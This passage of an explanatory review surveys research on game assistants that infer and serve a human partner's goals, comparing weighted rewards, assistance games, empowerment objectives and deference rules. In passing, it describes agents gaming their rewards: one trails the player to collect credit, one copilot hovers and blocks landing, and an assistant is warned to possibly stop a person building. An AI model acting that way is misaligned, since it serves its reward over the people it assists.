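| Single-step intent | 28 | 51.85% | 114.5 | 31.5 |
| IntentMCTS | 31 | 57.41% | 103 | 26.5 |

The paper reports that IntentMCTS had a success rate 18.52% higher than the shortest-path assistant, meaning 18.52 percentage points, or ten games. This difference is statistically borderline even if all the games are treated as independent (p ≈ 0.054), and the paper reports no significance test. The advantage over single-step intent is only three games, so the study is weak evidence that a whole route works better than a single step.

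Players also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with IntentMCTS than with either alternative, and more satisfaction. The paper shows these ratings only in a chart, without figures or tests. This comparison tests whether following the player's plan reduces frustration more directly than the Overcooked experiments did, because the shortest-path assistant ignored the player's route and IntentMCTS gave it weight. But IntentMCTS also won more often, which alone could explain the ratings. Players were more specific in their comments, saying they became frustrated when an assistant seemed to ignore the path they had marked. Some also used the marks in ways the designers had not planned, such as marking the cells around a closed room to show that they were trapped. The algorithm would treat those marks as a route to follow.

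### Training with partners who have preferences

Designers can also prepare an assistant for different plans before it meets any player. In 2023, Yu and colleagues introduced an influential way to do this, called hidden-utility self-play, which produced the assistant that coped with the script that favored tomatoes. In earlier methods, all the practice partners had pursued a high game score.

Hidden-utility self-play gives some partners a reward that differs from the game score. The designers list events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and a program gives each event a random weight. The weighted sum is the partner's hidden reward. A large weight on tomatoes, for example, produces a partner that cooks tomato soup. The program trains many such partners, discards near-duplicates and adds others that pursue the game score, for a pool of 36. The assistant, whose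 own reward is still the game score, then practises with partners drawn at random from the pool. It never sees the partners' hidden rewards, so it has to respond to what they do.

Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, tested the resulting assistant. During free play, they preferred it to three others that had trained only with score-seeking partners. When they then played for points in the tomato kitchen, it correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled tomato pot 1.41 times a round on average, while the others never did. In a kitchen with three pots, teams scored 383 points with it and between 317 and 324 with the others, mainly because it used the middle pot, which the others tended to neglect.

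In theory, the method could represent any player who does not adapt, because some hidden reward exists for any fixed way of playing. In practice, the pool covers only preferences that the designers' list of events can express, so it may have no counterpart for a player who mostly wants the assistant to keep out of the way. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the researchers trained each policy for 100 million time steps.

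Real players adapt and change their minds. Suppose a player in the shared kitchen takes ten steps towards their own counter and then decides to join the line. By then, ordinary Bayesian updating has put the odds at about 18,000 to 1 in favour of the solo plan, and the assistant follows only after eight steps in the new direction. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, shorten this delay with a rule called fixed share. After every update, the assistant takes a small part of its belief and divides it equally among all plans, so no plan's probability falls too low to recover. If that part is one tenth, the belief in the solo plan levels off at about 0.92, and the assistant follows the player to the line after two steps.

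The assistant TALENTS learns a set of partner types from recorded games between programs and trains a response to each. During play, it compares each type's predicted action with what the partner actually did. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without the fixed-share algorithm failed to adjust and scored lower in the second half. In a study with 119 people, TALENTS achieved higher team scores than two comparison agents. It can only recognize partners similar to those in its training data, so if a player does something new, it can at best use its response to the closest type it knows.

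### Does predicting the player serve the player?

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) describes PIP, an agent that works in a burrito kitchen where each cook sees only the 7 by 7 cells around them, so its partner is often out of sight. During training, a program generates practice partners with many styles of play. PIP also learns to estimate where its partner is and what the partner will do next, and it uses these estimates to choose its own actions.

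Sixty-six people played a two-minute game with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three agents had trained with generated partners, but two of them, GOAT and GAMMA, had no separate component for predicting those partners.

| | PIP | GOAT | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 476.0 | 370.4 | 355.7 |
| Players who ranked it first | 48 (72.7%) | 8 (12.1%) | 10 (15.2%) |
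| Predictability, from 1 to 7 | 4.83 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Adaptability, from 1 to 7 | 4.89 | 3.11 | 3.29 |

These differences are large and statistically significant. Tests with programs as partners suggest that prediction was partly responsible. In the most open kitchen, GAMMA scored 163 points. Better practice partners raised the score to 182, and adding the predictions raised it to 249. But only adding a prediction task to GAMMA's training lowered its score to 89, so the benefit depends on how the agent uses the prediction.

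PIP uses the player's plan only to raise the team's score, and its reward doesn't depend on whether the player carries out that plan. The main reward comes from delivered dishes, and both cooks receive the same amount whoever delivers them. Early in training, PIP also gets small rewards for useful steps it takes itself, but these shrink towards zero.

PIP's predictions are also much narrower than a plan. One of its two forecasts of the player's actions covers less than a second, and the other gives most of its weight to the following five seconds or so. Its forecasts of the player's location reach two seconds ahead. These forecasts are enough for PIP to avoid a collision or have a plate ready, but they don't include why the player is chopping mushrooms or whether the player would mind if somebody else did it.

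In many situations this makes no difference, because the assistant scores most by fitting in with the player, as in the shared kitchen. This may be why people liked PIP so much. The difference matters when the team scores the same either way. If PIP can predict that the player is about to collect a finished dish, it can also get there first without losing any reward. Better prediction could then lead to more steals, in which the assistant takes a target the player was already pursuing. The study did not report steals. Players gave PIP its lowest rating, 4.35 out of 7, for how well its role complemented theirs, though it still beat both other agents on this.

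The researchers could have tested this without recruiting anyone, because their twelve test partners in each burrito kitchen were programs with known preferences, such as a reward for plating food or a penalty for washing dishes. They measured each team's score but not how fully each partner's preferences were satisfied. If PIP also came first on that measure, it would at least be serving preferences as a side effect.

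In an assistance game, by contrast, serving the person is the objective. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a game in which a person and a robot share one reward, which reflects the person's goal, but only the person knows that goal, so the robot has to infer it from the person's actions. What the assistant learns about the player therefore changes its goal, whereas what PIP learns only changes how it pursues deliveries. This makes a wrong inference more serious. If PIP misjudges a clumsy player, it gets in the way for a few seconds but still tries to deliver burritos. An assistant in an assistance game could spend the rest of the round working towards something that neither the player nor the team wants.

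## Weighting the player's goals against the team's score

PIP could predict what the player was about to do, but its reward counted only finished dishes. An assistant will give up some of the team's score for the player's sake only if its reward includes what the player wants. The most direct method is to add a second reward for the player's wishes and weight the two rewards.

### A weighted sum

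Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that share a task but prefer different ways of doing it, like musicians who have their own tastes but play for one audience. Each agent maximises

α × (team reward) + (1 − α) × (individual reward)

where α is between 0 and 1. An agent with α = 1 cares only about the team, and each agent can have a different α.

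The researchers asked when the team-optimal plan is stable, meaning that no member would do better by leaving it while the others keep to it. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that leaving the plan would raise a member's individual reward by *G* and lower the team reward by *L*. The member stays if the weighted loss is larger than the weighted gain:

α*L* > (1 − α)*G*, which rearranges to α > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

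In a larger game, every alternative action of every member adds another condition of this kind, and all of them must hold.

In the shared kitchen, suppose the player enjoys working alone and values it at 10 points. If the player leaves the assembly line while the assistant stays there, the team score falls from 80 to 40. So *G* is 10, *L* is 40, and the assembly line is stable when the player's α is above 10 / 50 = 0.2. The player's weighted reward at three values of α shows what this does and doesn't guarantee:

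| Player's α | Both work the line | Player leaves, assistant stays at the line | Both work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 25 | 35 |

The player leaves the line when α is 0.1 and stays when it is 0.25 or 0.5. Both working alone is also stable at any weight. A player who left their own counter for an empty line would lose 20 points of team score and the enjoyment, and an assistant that cared only about the score would also lose 20 points by moving. The weights therefore don't determine which of the two plans the team plays. Durugkar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that other equilibria may exist. At 0.25, the line is stable even though the player would be happier if both worked alone. The player prefers the line only when α is above one third.

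The value of α can also be interpreted only with the units of the two rewards. If the player valued working alone at 20 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.33. A designer can read the team score off the screen but has to estimate how many points a player's enjoyment is worth.

The designer cannot set a human player's α, only the assistant's reward, where the second term would stand for the player's enjoyment. In the kitchen, the weight on that term often doesn't change the assistant's choice. Once the player has decided to work alone, the player gets the 10 points of enjoyment whatever the assistant does, so the assistant still compares team scores of 60 and 40 and goes to its own counter. The weight matters when the assistant's action affects the player's enjoyment. Suppose the assistant moves first and the player usually follows. Leading the player to the line is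 worth 80α, and settling at its own counter is worth 60α + 10(1 − α), so the assistant leads the player to the line only if α is above one third. In the coin example, the team gets the coin either way, so the assistant leaves it for the player at any α below 1.

### Preferences that raised the team's score

In experiments, Durugkar and colleagues found that teams whose members gave some weight to their own preferences did better at the shared task than teams whose members cared only about the task. The researchers had expected that, at best, these preferences would do no harm.

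In one task, four predators chase one prey around a 10-by-10 grid and catch it by surrounding it on all four sides. The team gets +1 for a catch and −1 if the prey is still free after 100 steps. Each predator's preference was one of four existing ways of playing. Three of these could catch the prey, and the fourth was to move at random. After 34 trial runs, an automatic search found that weights of about 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35 on the team reward worked best. With these weights, the predators caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, less than half as many as the strongest alternative took.

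In the other task, four agents each played one note at a time and had to form valid chords without repeating themselves. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations are valid. The best weights here were much higher, at 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, and with them the team scored over three times as much as it did with all four weights at 1.

The preferences likely helped by acting as hints. The hunters' team reward arrives only at the end of a round, whereas a preference copied from a competent hunter gives feedback at every step. The researchers mention that such rewards can direct exploration, but it is hard to explain this way why some weight on the preference for random moves also beat none. They say their theory does not explain the improvement.

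These teams had no human members, so the results do not show that giving weight to a person's preferences raises the score. A player may want to work alone in the kitchen for reasons unrelated to making more soup. The search also chose the weights that gave the best team performance, and nobody measured how well each agent achieved its own goals.

Which member gets which weight can also matter. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose a number. The team does best when the numbers are a set distance apart and centred on zero, and two further objectives pull towards +1 and −1. If both agents weight these objectives the same way, their best score is −1.5625. Giving each agent more weight on the objective that suits its part raises the score to −1.5, but swapping the two sets of weights lowers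 it to −1.75.

### Rewarding the assistant only for its help

In Honor of Kings, Gao and colleagues used a weighted reward for the player's benefit. Besides victory, the goals players named most often in their survey were a high MVP score, taking part in team fights, highlights such as double kills, and collecting resources. The researchers wrote a reward for these four goals by hand. For example, a kill by the player adds 1 point, a death subtracts 1, and a multiple kill adds 2.

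They began with Wukong, an existing agent trained to win, and a program that imitates strong human players and could stand in for a person during training. Their simplest method added the player's reward, multiplied by 2, to Wukong's own. (They also call this multiplier α, but here a larger α favours the player.) In 10,000 simulated matches, this agent improved the simulated player's results on all four goals, but its team won far less often. It had learned to follow the player for the whole match.

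The researchers blame the way the reward assigns credit. A good player gets kills and joins fights without any help. If the assistant receives points whenever this happens, it is rewarded for standing nearby and learns to do so. Four teammates who all trail one player also leave the rest of the map undefended.

Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, pays the assistant only for what it adds. It has two stages:

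1. The original Wukong agent plays with the simulated player, without learning anything. A neural network learns to predict, from any situation in the match, how much of the four-goal reward the player will go on to collect. This prediction is the baseline value.
2. The baseline network stays fixed while the agent trains further. The human gain from an action is the reward the player then collects minus the baseline value. A second network learns the average size of the positive gains in each situation, and the agent learns to prefer actions that do better than this average.

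In the coin example, suppose the player behind the obstacle would get the coin one time in ten alongside the original agent. If the assistant pulls the obstacle away and the player takes the coin, the gain is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If there is no obstacle and the player would already get the coin nine times in ten, the gain from an assistant that just tags along is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when the player takes the coin. Both gains are measured against playing with an agent that ignores the player, not against playing without a teammate.

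The new method may work mainly because it ignores actions with no positive gain. The baseline alone probably doesn't explain the result. In the standard theory of this kind of training, subtracting a number that depends only on the current situation makes learning less noisy but does not change which actions it favours on average, and the agent that trailed the player already had such a number subtracted from its reward. The paper's text describes ignoring these actions as a filter on the agent's training, but the pseudocode applies the filter only to the network that estimates gains. A designer who wants to copy the method would have to test which part matters.

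Training on the player's goals still made the agent somewhat worse at winning, so in half of the second-stage training matches, the researchers used teams made up only of agents playing to win. They also gave the agent a switch, called the task gate, that controls whether it helps the player or just tries to win. During a match, the agent's original value network estimates how well the team is doing. The agent helps the player when the estimate is above a threshold and goes back to just trying to win when it drops below. In simulation, a higher threshold led to more wins and less progress on the player's goals.

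The gate lets the assistant help with a player's own goals only when the team is doing well enough. This suits a player who wants to win first and enjoy the match second. It would suit others badly, because a player in a losing match may have nothing left to play for except a few highlights. The gate withdraws help at that point, while a deference rule would continue it.

Increasing the weight on the player's goals had a similar drawback. As the weight rose, the simulated player did better on the four goals, but the team won less. When the weight was too high, the player's MVP score also fell, so even a designer who cared only about the player's personal results would have to protect the team's ability to win.

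### Six hundred matches with people

Fifteen Honor of Kings players from the top 1% and 15 from the top 30% then played 20 matches each, with four identical agents as teammates. Each match used either Wukong or the gain-trained agent, chosen at random, and the players were not told which. The study left out the agent that followed the player because it rarely won.

| | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with gain-trained agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with gain-trained agent |
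|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights per match | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share of team fights joined | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources collected | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

With the gain-trained agent, the weaker group had a higher MVP score, more highlights and more resources than the stronger group had with Wukong. Both groups won fewer matches with the gain-trained agent than with Wukong.

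The fall in wins could be due to chance. Each group played 300 matches, about 150 with each agent, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of 5 to 6 percentage points. That is as large as the falls of 5.3 and 4 points. Combining the groups gives a fall of 4.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 12.4 to a rise of 3.1 (p ≈ 0.24). Reliably detecting a fall of 5 points would take about 1,600 matches with each agent. The fall is probably still real, because a slight fall also appeared in the much larger simulation, but its size with human players is uncertain.

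The evidence is better for the personal goals, except for resources. The paper gives standard deviations without explaining whether they describe matches or players. Those for highlights are too small to describe single matches, because each match has a whole number of highlights, so the standard deviations most likely describe players' averages. If so, the improvements in MVP score, highlights and participation are each more than three standard errors. The improvement in resources is only about one, although comparing each player with themselves might give a clearer result.

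Players rated their overall experience from 1 to 5 after every match. The average rose from 3.06 to 4.22 in the stronger group and from 2.40 to 4.01 in the weaker one. Players received $5 for each match and another $2 for each win, so they had a reason to care about losing. This is good evidence that players will accept a somewhat lower chance of winning from an assistant that serves their own goals. The ratings do not isolate the effect of serving those goals, because players also found the new agent's behaviour much more reasonable, and the study did not ask about frustration.

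In one recorded scene, a player was fighting a monster for its reward, and Wukong competed for the reward and stole it. In the same situation, the gain-trained agent left the monster to the player. But this agent had learned the same four goals for every player. A player who wanted to lose as few lives as possible, or to scout for the team, would have received help with someone else's goals.

### Assistance games

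Gao and colleagues needed a list of goals, a reward for each and a weight for the whole list. An assistance game replaces these with the player's own reward, which the assistant has to infer. The team score counts as much as the player cares about it, so the designer has no α to choose.

Because the assistant's reward depends on what the player wants, finding out can raise that reward. Suppose half of all players in the shared kitchen care only about the score, the other half enjoy working alone enough to add 30 points, and both types will go along with whatever the assistant starts. Going straight to the line is worth 80 with either type. Going straight to its own counter is worth 60 with players who care only about the score and 90 with those who enjoy working alone, an average of 75. If the assistant first watches what the player does, which loses 2 points, and then goes along with it,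 it averages (80 + 90) / 2 − 2 = 83. Watching first is the best of the three choices, and it follows from the reward without being programmed separately.

The main objection is that real assistance games are too hard to solve. The assistant has to plan while unsure of its goal, which takes enormous computation, and it needs an accurate model of how people act on their goals. Until recently, researchers had solved only small examples with about ten possible goals.

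*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which a person builds a house in Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the plans. There are over 10^400 possible houses. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1 point, whoever places it.

An assistant trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to build almost nothing, because it didn't know the plans and got most blocks wrong at first. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a tree search like the one in IntentMCTS uses these estimates to choose a move. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house. The person needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair finished more of the house.

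The model of the person made a large difference. Models that assumed people act almost optimally, including an approximation of the Boltzmann model, built houses much faster than real people, predicted people's actions badly, and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 building sessions.

After a practice round, sixteen people then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper and 4.0 for that helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, AssistanceZero removed the rest of the extra blocks.

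This work is a good reply to the claim that assistance games only work in toy examples, but it is weaker evidence about serving a player's own goals, because the researchers gave each person a house to build. The reward also counts only the finished house, so the assistant has no reason to leave the player the parts they enjoy. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, which made learning easier. They warned that such an assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

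*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the person sees what they currently want and acts, and the assistant sees only the action and responds. With ten possible wishes and five actions each for the person and the assistant, there are already about 30 billion pairs of policies. The paper presents efficient algorithms that, over many rounds, score at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best pair would have scored. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about which problems computers can solve quickly is wrong.

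This guarantee holds even in the hardest games, and many games will go much better. In the kitchen, it would guarantee only 51 of the 80 points, less than the team gets when both work alone. It also requires the person to follow an algorithm that rarely changes their habits, so that the assistant can keep up. The person's wishes may change from round to round but not in response to what happens in the game, so the theory doesn't cover a player who comes to like the assembly line because the assistant showed them how well it works.

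### Keeping the player's options open

Assistance games also assume that there is a true reward for the assistant to discover. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) cites arguments that people's goals change and that nobody can identify them reliably from behaviour. An assistant can avoid this problem by expanding what the player is able to do, whatever the player's goals are.

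Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. It is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of the person's actions and the state that follows, where mutual information is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If each action always has the same result from a given state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. A player who is boxed in can reach only one state, so their empowerment is log 1 = 0. Opening a way to three other rooms lets the player reach any of them or stay put, which makes four states, or 2 bits. A second door into one of those rooms doesn't increase empowerment, because the player can still reach only the same four states.

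In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants on the ordinary reward plus a weight times the person's empowerment. They first compared this with goal inference in a simulation where four heavy blocks surrounded a person. The assistant could move the blocks but did not know the person's destination.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the destination | Average steps when successful |
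|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, neither of them right | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infer the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increase empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal was faster when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the assistant sometimes put a block on the cell the person wanted. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither made progress. The empowerment assistant would have moved the block simply because it was in the way.

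Twenty people then tried to land a spacecraft in a video game with a copilot that could change their commands but couldn't see the landing site. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so the copilot tried ten random continuations and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the empowerment term (p < 0.0001). They agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher on average with it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Some said it steadied the craft but reduced their control over steering.

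The copilot's behavior again depended heavily on the weight. The researchers chose 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot hovered and prevented the person from landing, because a craft on the ground can't move anywhere else.

The main objection to empowerment is that achieving a goal often means giving up other options, so an assistant that protects those options will get in the way. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which made the method practical in larger environments, raises this problem itself. A couple who have a child can choose from fewer holidays, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from having children. In a cooking game, an onion in the pot can no longer go into anything else, so an assistant that optimized only for empowerment might keep the player's ingredients out of the soup.

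One reply is to keep the weight low and switch to the player's goal when it is clear, which Du and colleagues suggest for future work. More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) changed what the assistant does. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, they trained a language model to suggest code for the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

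Their method trains the assistant without any information about what a program is for. It takes a program that someone has already written, picks a point in it and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. It then trains the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, the running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41, so the assistant learns to suggest the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

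Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version of the same model, which could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Fourteen (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.03. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, which were about half as long, so people may have preferred it only because it interrupted them less. All the tasks were competition-style programming problems.

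In the kitchen, such an assistant would add the third onion to a pot that already holds two, and leave the player to decide what to cook next. This removes the conflict with goals that close off options, since the assistant helps with steps the player was going to take anyway. But players don't always want to hand over a predictable step. In the coin example, the player's most predictable step once the obstacle is gone is to walk over to the coin, so the assistant would take the coin instead of leaving it to the player.

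Empowering one player can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to small grid worlds where an assistant moved boxes for somebody else. Compared with an assistant that had not learned to help, the assistant reduced the bystander's control over their surroundings in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the set-up. Even when the layout stayed the same, the rate depended strongly on the assistant's objective. In response, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines the empowerment of everyone affected into one objective. Applying this to an assistant with several human teammates, as in a five-player battle game, requires deciding how much weight each player's options should get relative to the others'.

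## Writing the priority as rules

A designer who gives the player's wishes a weight often can't predict what the assistant will do. In Honor of Kings, the agent trained on human gain left a monster to the player who was fighting it, but only because training happened to produce that behavior. The designer could instead have written a rule telling the agent to leave a monster alone if the player is already fighting it. This is a deference rule, a fixed instruction that makes the assistant give way to the player in a stated situation, no matter how many points it could earn otherwise.

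### Five agents built on one planner

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025) compares five agents that adapt to a human partner in different ways and to different degrees. The player and the agent each steer an avatar around a circular arena. Targets worth 0 to 15 points enter at the edge, cross in a straight line and leave. When the player clicks on a target, their avatar moves to intercept it, and a cross-hair shows which target each teammate is pursuing. Only one teammate can catch each target. The screen shows the player's score, the agent's score and the team score, and the goal is to maximize the team score.

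This game is well suited to testing rules because the agent gets the player's current plan directly from clicks and doesn't have to infer anything from movements.

All five agents use the same planner. It lists every sequence of up to three targets that the agent could catch, adds up the points and picks the sequence with the highest total. Later targets count for less, because something better may appear in the meantime. Each new target that the planner expects before a catch takes 10% off the value, so a 10-point target counts as 9 points after one expected arrival and 8.1 after two. The agent switches plans only if the new one is at least 20% better, so it would give up a 20-point plan for one worth 24 points but not for one worth 23. In pilot tests, players found the agent erratic when this threshold was lower and rigid when it was higher.

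The agents differ only in the rule added to the planner:

- **Ignorant** has no added rule and no information about the player's clicks.
- **Omit** leaves out the target the player has clicked, and any others the player will catch on the way there. If the player clicks on something else, the old target becomes available again.
- **Divide** follows the Omit rule and also stays out of the player's half of the arena. The dividing line moves as the player moves.
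- **Delay** follows the Omit rule but waits after each catch for about as long as the player has recently been taking to choose a new target.
- **Bottom-Feeder** follows the Omit rule but goes for the lowest-value targets first.

Mayer and colleagues analysed results from 287 people recruited online. Each person played with two of the five agents, for three minutes at a time, once with at most five targets in the arena and once with at most fifteen. The agents changed colour between the two halves, so players had no reason to think the pair was the same. After each half, players rated both agents and chose the one they preferred.

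### Team scores, steals and choices

The Ignorant agent collected the most points for itself, and its human partners collected the fewest. When targets were scarce, teams with the Ignorant agent had the highest team score, closely followed by teams with Omit. When targets were plentiful, teams with Omit were slightly ahead, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The Omit rule therefore reduced the team's score by little or nothing.

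The Ignorant agent also committed the most steals, which the researchers counted whenever one member marked a target first and the other caught it. Players chose it far less often than any other agent:

| Agent | Chosen when targets were scarce | Chosen when targets were plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |

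About 29 people compared each pair of agents, so each percentage is based on roughly 115 choices and has a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points. The order of the top two agents in each column is uncertain, but the Ignorant agent is clearly last.

The Omit rule's small loss in team score depends partly on which agent it is compared with. The researchers call the Ignorant agent performance-maximising, but its planner counts only its own catches. It treats a 12-point target as 12 points gained even if the player was about to catch it, in which case the team gains only the time that the player saves. An agent that planned for the whole team would also leave many of the player's targets alone. The experiment therefore shows that deferring to the player lowers the team's score only slightly compared with ignoring the player, but not how far either agent falls short of the best possible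 teammate.

### Unequal scores mattered more than high ones

To find out why players preferred one agent over another, the researchers used a statistical model to predict each choice from the differences between the two agents. Players tended to choose the agent whose score was closer to their own, though they minded the gap less when they were ahead. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that stole more.

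Neither the player's own score nor the agent's score had a noteworthy effect. The researchers used Bayes factors, which show how strongly the data favour including a variable in the model. They count a value above 3 as moderate evidence for an effect and a value below one third as moderate evidence against it. The Bayes factor for unequal scores was 7 when targets were scarce and 272 when they were plentiful. The four values for the two scores themselves were between 0.8 and 1.4, so a small effect remains possible.

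The direct comparisons make a large effect unlikely. When targets were scarce, players' personal scores were highest with Delay, yet 77% of those who compared it with Omit chose Omit. The higher score did not make up for whatever they disliked about waiting for a slow partner.

Part of the difference between steals and scores is arithmetic. If the agent takes a 10-point target that the player would have caught, the team score stays the same, but the player has 10 points fewer and the agent 10 more, so the gap between them shifts by 20. A designer who looks only at the team score would not notice anything wrong.

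These results also suggest that players like considerate assistants for their consideration, not only because they are more predictable and competent. Players' ratings of how well they understood the agent's intentions did not differ between the five agents. When targets were scarce, they also rated Ignorant, Divide and Delay as equally competent. Yet 76% preferred Divide to Ignorant, and 79% preferred Delay to Ignorant. One player wrote of a favoured agent that "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target".

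This is better evidence that players value consideration in itself than the Hanabi and Overcooked experiments provided. It is still not a clean test, because players also scored more points with the considerate agents when targets were scarce, and the questionnaire did not ask about frustration. The ratings as a whole predicted 84% and 81% of choices, while measurements from the game predicted 62%. But players gave their ratings just before choosing, so a player who already preferred one agent may have rated it higher on everything.

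### Why the best rule depended on the number of targets

Bottom-Feeder and Omit differ only in which targets they take first. Among players who compared them, 56% preferred Bottom-Feeder when targets were scarce, but only 16% did when targets were plentiful.

Suppose the player has claimed one target and the remaining three are worth 9, 4 and 2 points. If the agent has time to catch all three, it collects 15 points in any order, and starting with the lowest-value ones leaves the 9-point target available to the player for longer. Now suppose fourteen targets remain and the agent has time for three. Omit might collect targets worth 12, 11 and 9, for 32 points, while Bottom-Feeder collects targets worth 1, 1 and 2, for 4 points. The player cannot catch all the valuable targets alone, so many leave the arena while the agent chases almost worthless ones. With plentiful targets, players rated Bottom-Feeder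 less competent than every other agent, including the Ignorant one.

The Divide rule, by contrast, can leave the agent idle when there are few targets. With at most five in the arena, the agent's half holds two or three on average and sometimes none, while the player may have more than they can reach. With fifteen, each half has enough targets to keep the player and the agent busy without meeting, and Divide beat Omit by 71% to 29% in the direct comparison.

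Omit was close to the top in both conditions, probably because it rules out the least. It stops the agent from taking the player's targets and leaves every other decision to the planner. A designer who doesn't know how crowded the game will be should start with a narrow rule like this one and add broader ones only after testing them.

### When a rule works better than a weight

The Omit rule is equivalent to a very large weight. Imagine that the planner subtracts a penalty from any plan that includes the player's target, and that the agent plans one catch at a time. The player has clicked on a target, and the best other target is worth 5 points:

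| Value of the player's target | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 | Omit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 6 − 4 = 2, leaves it | 6 − 8 = −2, leaves it | Leaves it |
| 12 points | 12 − 4 = 8, takes it | 12 − 8 = 4, leaves it | Leaves it |
| 15 points | 15 − 4 = 11, takes it | 15 − 8 = 7, takes it | Leaves it |

With a small penalty, the agent leaves the player the low-value targets and takes the high-value ones, which the player probably wanted most. No target is worth more than 15 points, so any penalty above 15 has the same effect as the rule. Here the rule is simpler to write and easier for the player to rely on, and the designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty.

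But a rule has to refer to something the assistant can observe, and that may be a poor guide to what the player will achieve. In this game, a player can click on a target that is too far away to catch. The avatar then runs to the edge of the arena and stays there until the next click. The Omit agent, as the paper describes it, would leave that target alone even if the agent were close enough to catch it easily. The target would leave the arena and nobody would get the points. A weight on the player's actual score would avoid this mistake, because leaving the target would add nothing to that score.

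A rule is therefore the better choice when the assistant can see what the player is pursuing and giving way to the player usually lowers the team's score only slightly. A weight is better when the effect on the score varies so much that a rule would need a long list of exceptions.

### Letting the player set the behaviour

Mayer and colleagues chose the rules, and players could only say which agent they preferred. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, let players choose the agent's behaviour. They trained an Overcooked agent with a method they call behaviour shaping, which adds a bonus to the ordinary reward for each of three jobs: putting an onion in a pot, plating a soup and delivering it. At the start of every training round, the program draws a random weight, sometimes negative, for each bonus and gives the weights to the agent as input. The agent learns a single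 policy whose behaviour depends on the weights. Players can later set each weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage").

Both cooks earn 1 point for any delivered soup. Looking only at the delivery bonus, the agent's reward is:

| Setting for delivery | Agent delivers the soup | Player delivers the soup |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Neutral | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Discourage | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |

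At the neutral setting, the agent's reward is the same whoever delivers, as in the coin example. If the player discourages the agent from delivering, the agent earns more by leaving deliveries to the player. For the player, this setting works much like a deference rule, but the agent is still following weights and may depart from the setting when another action earns more.

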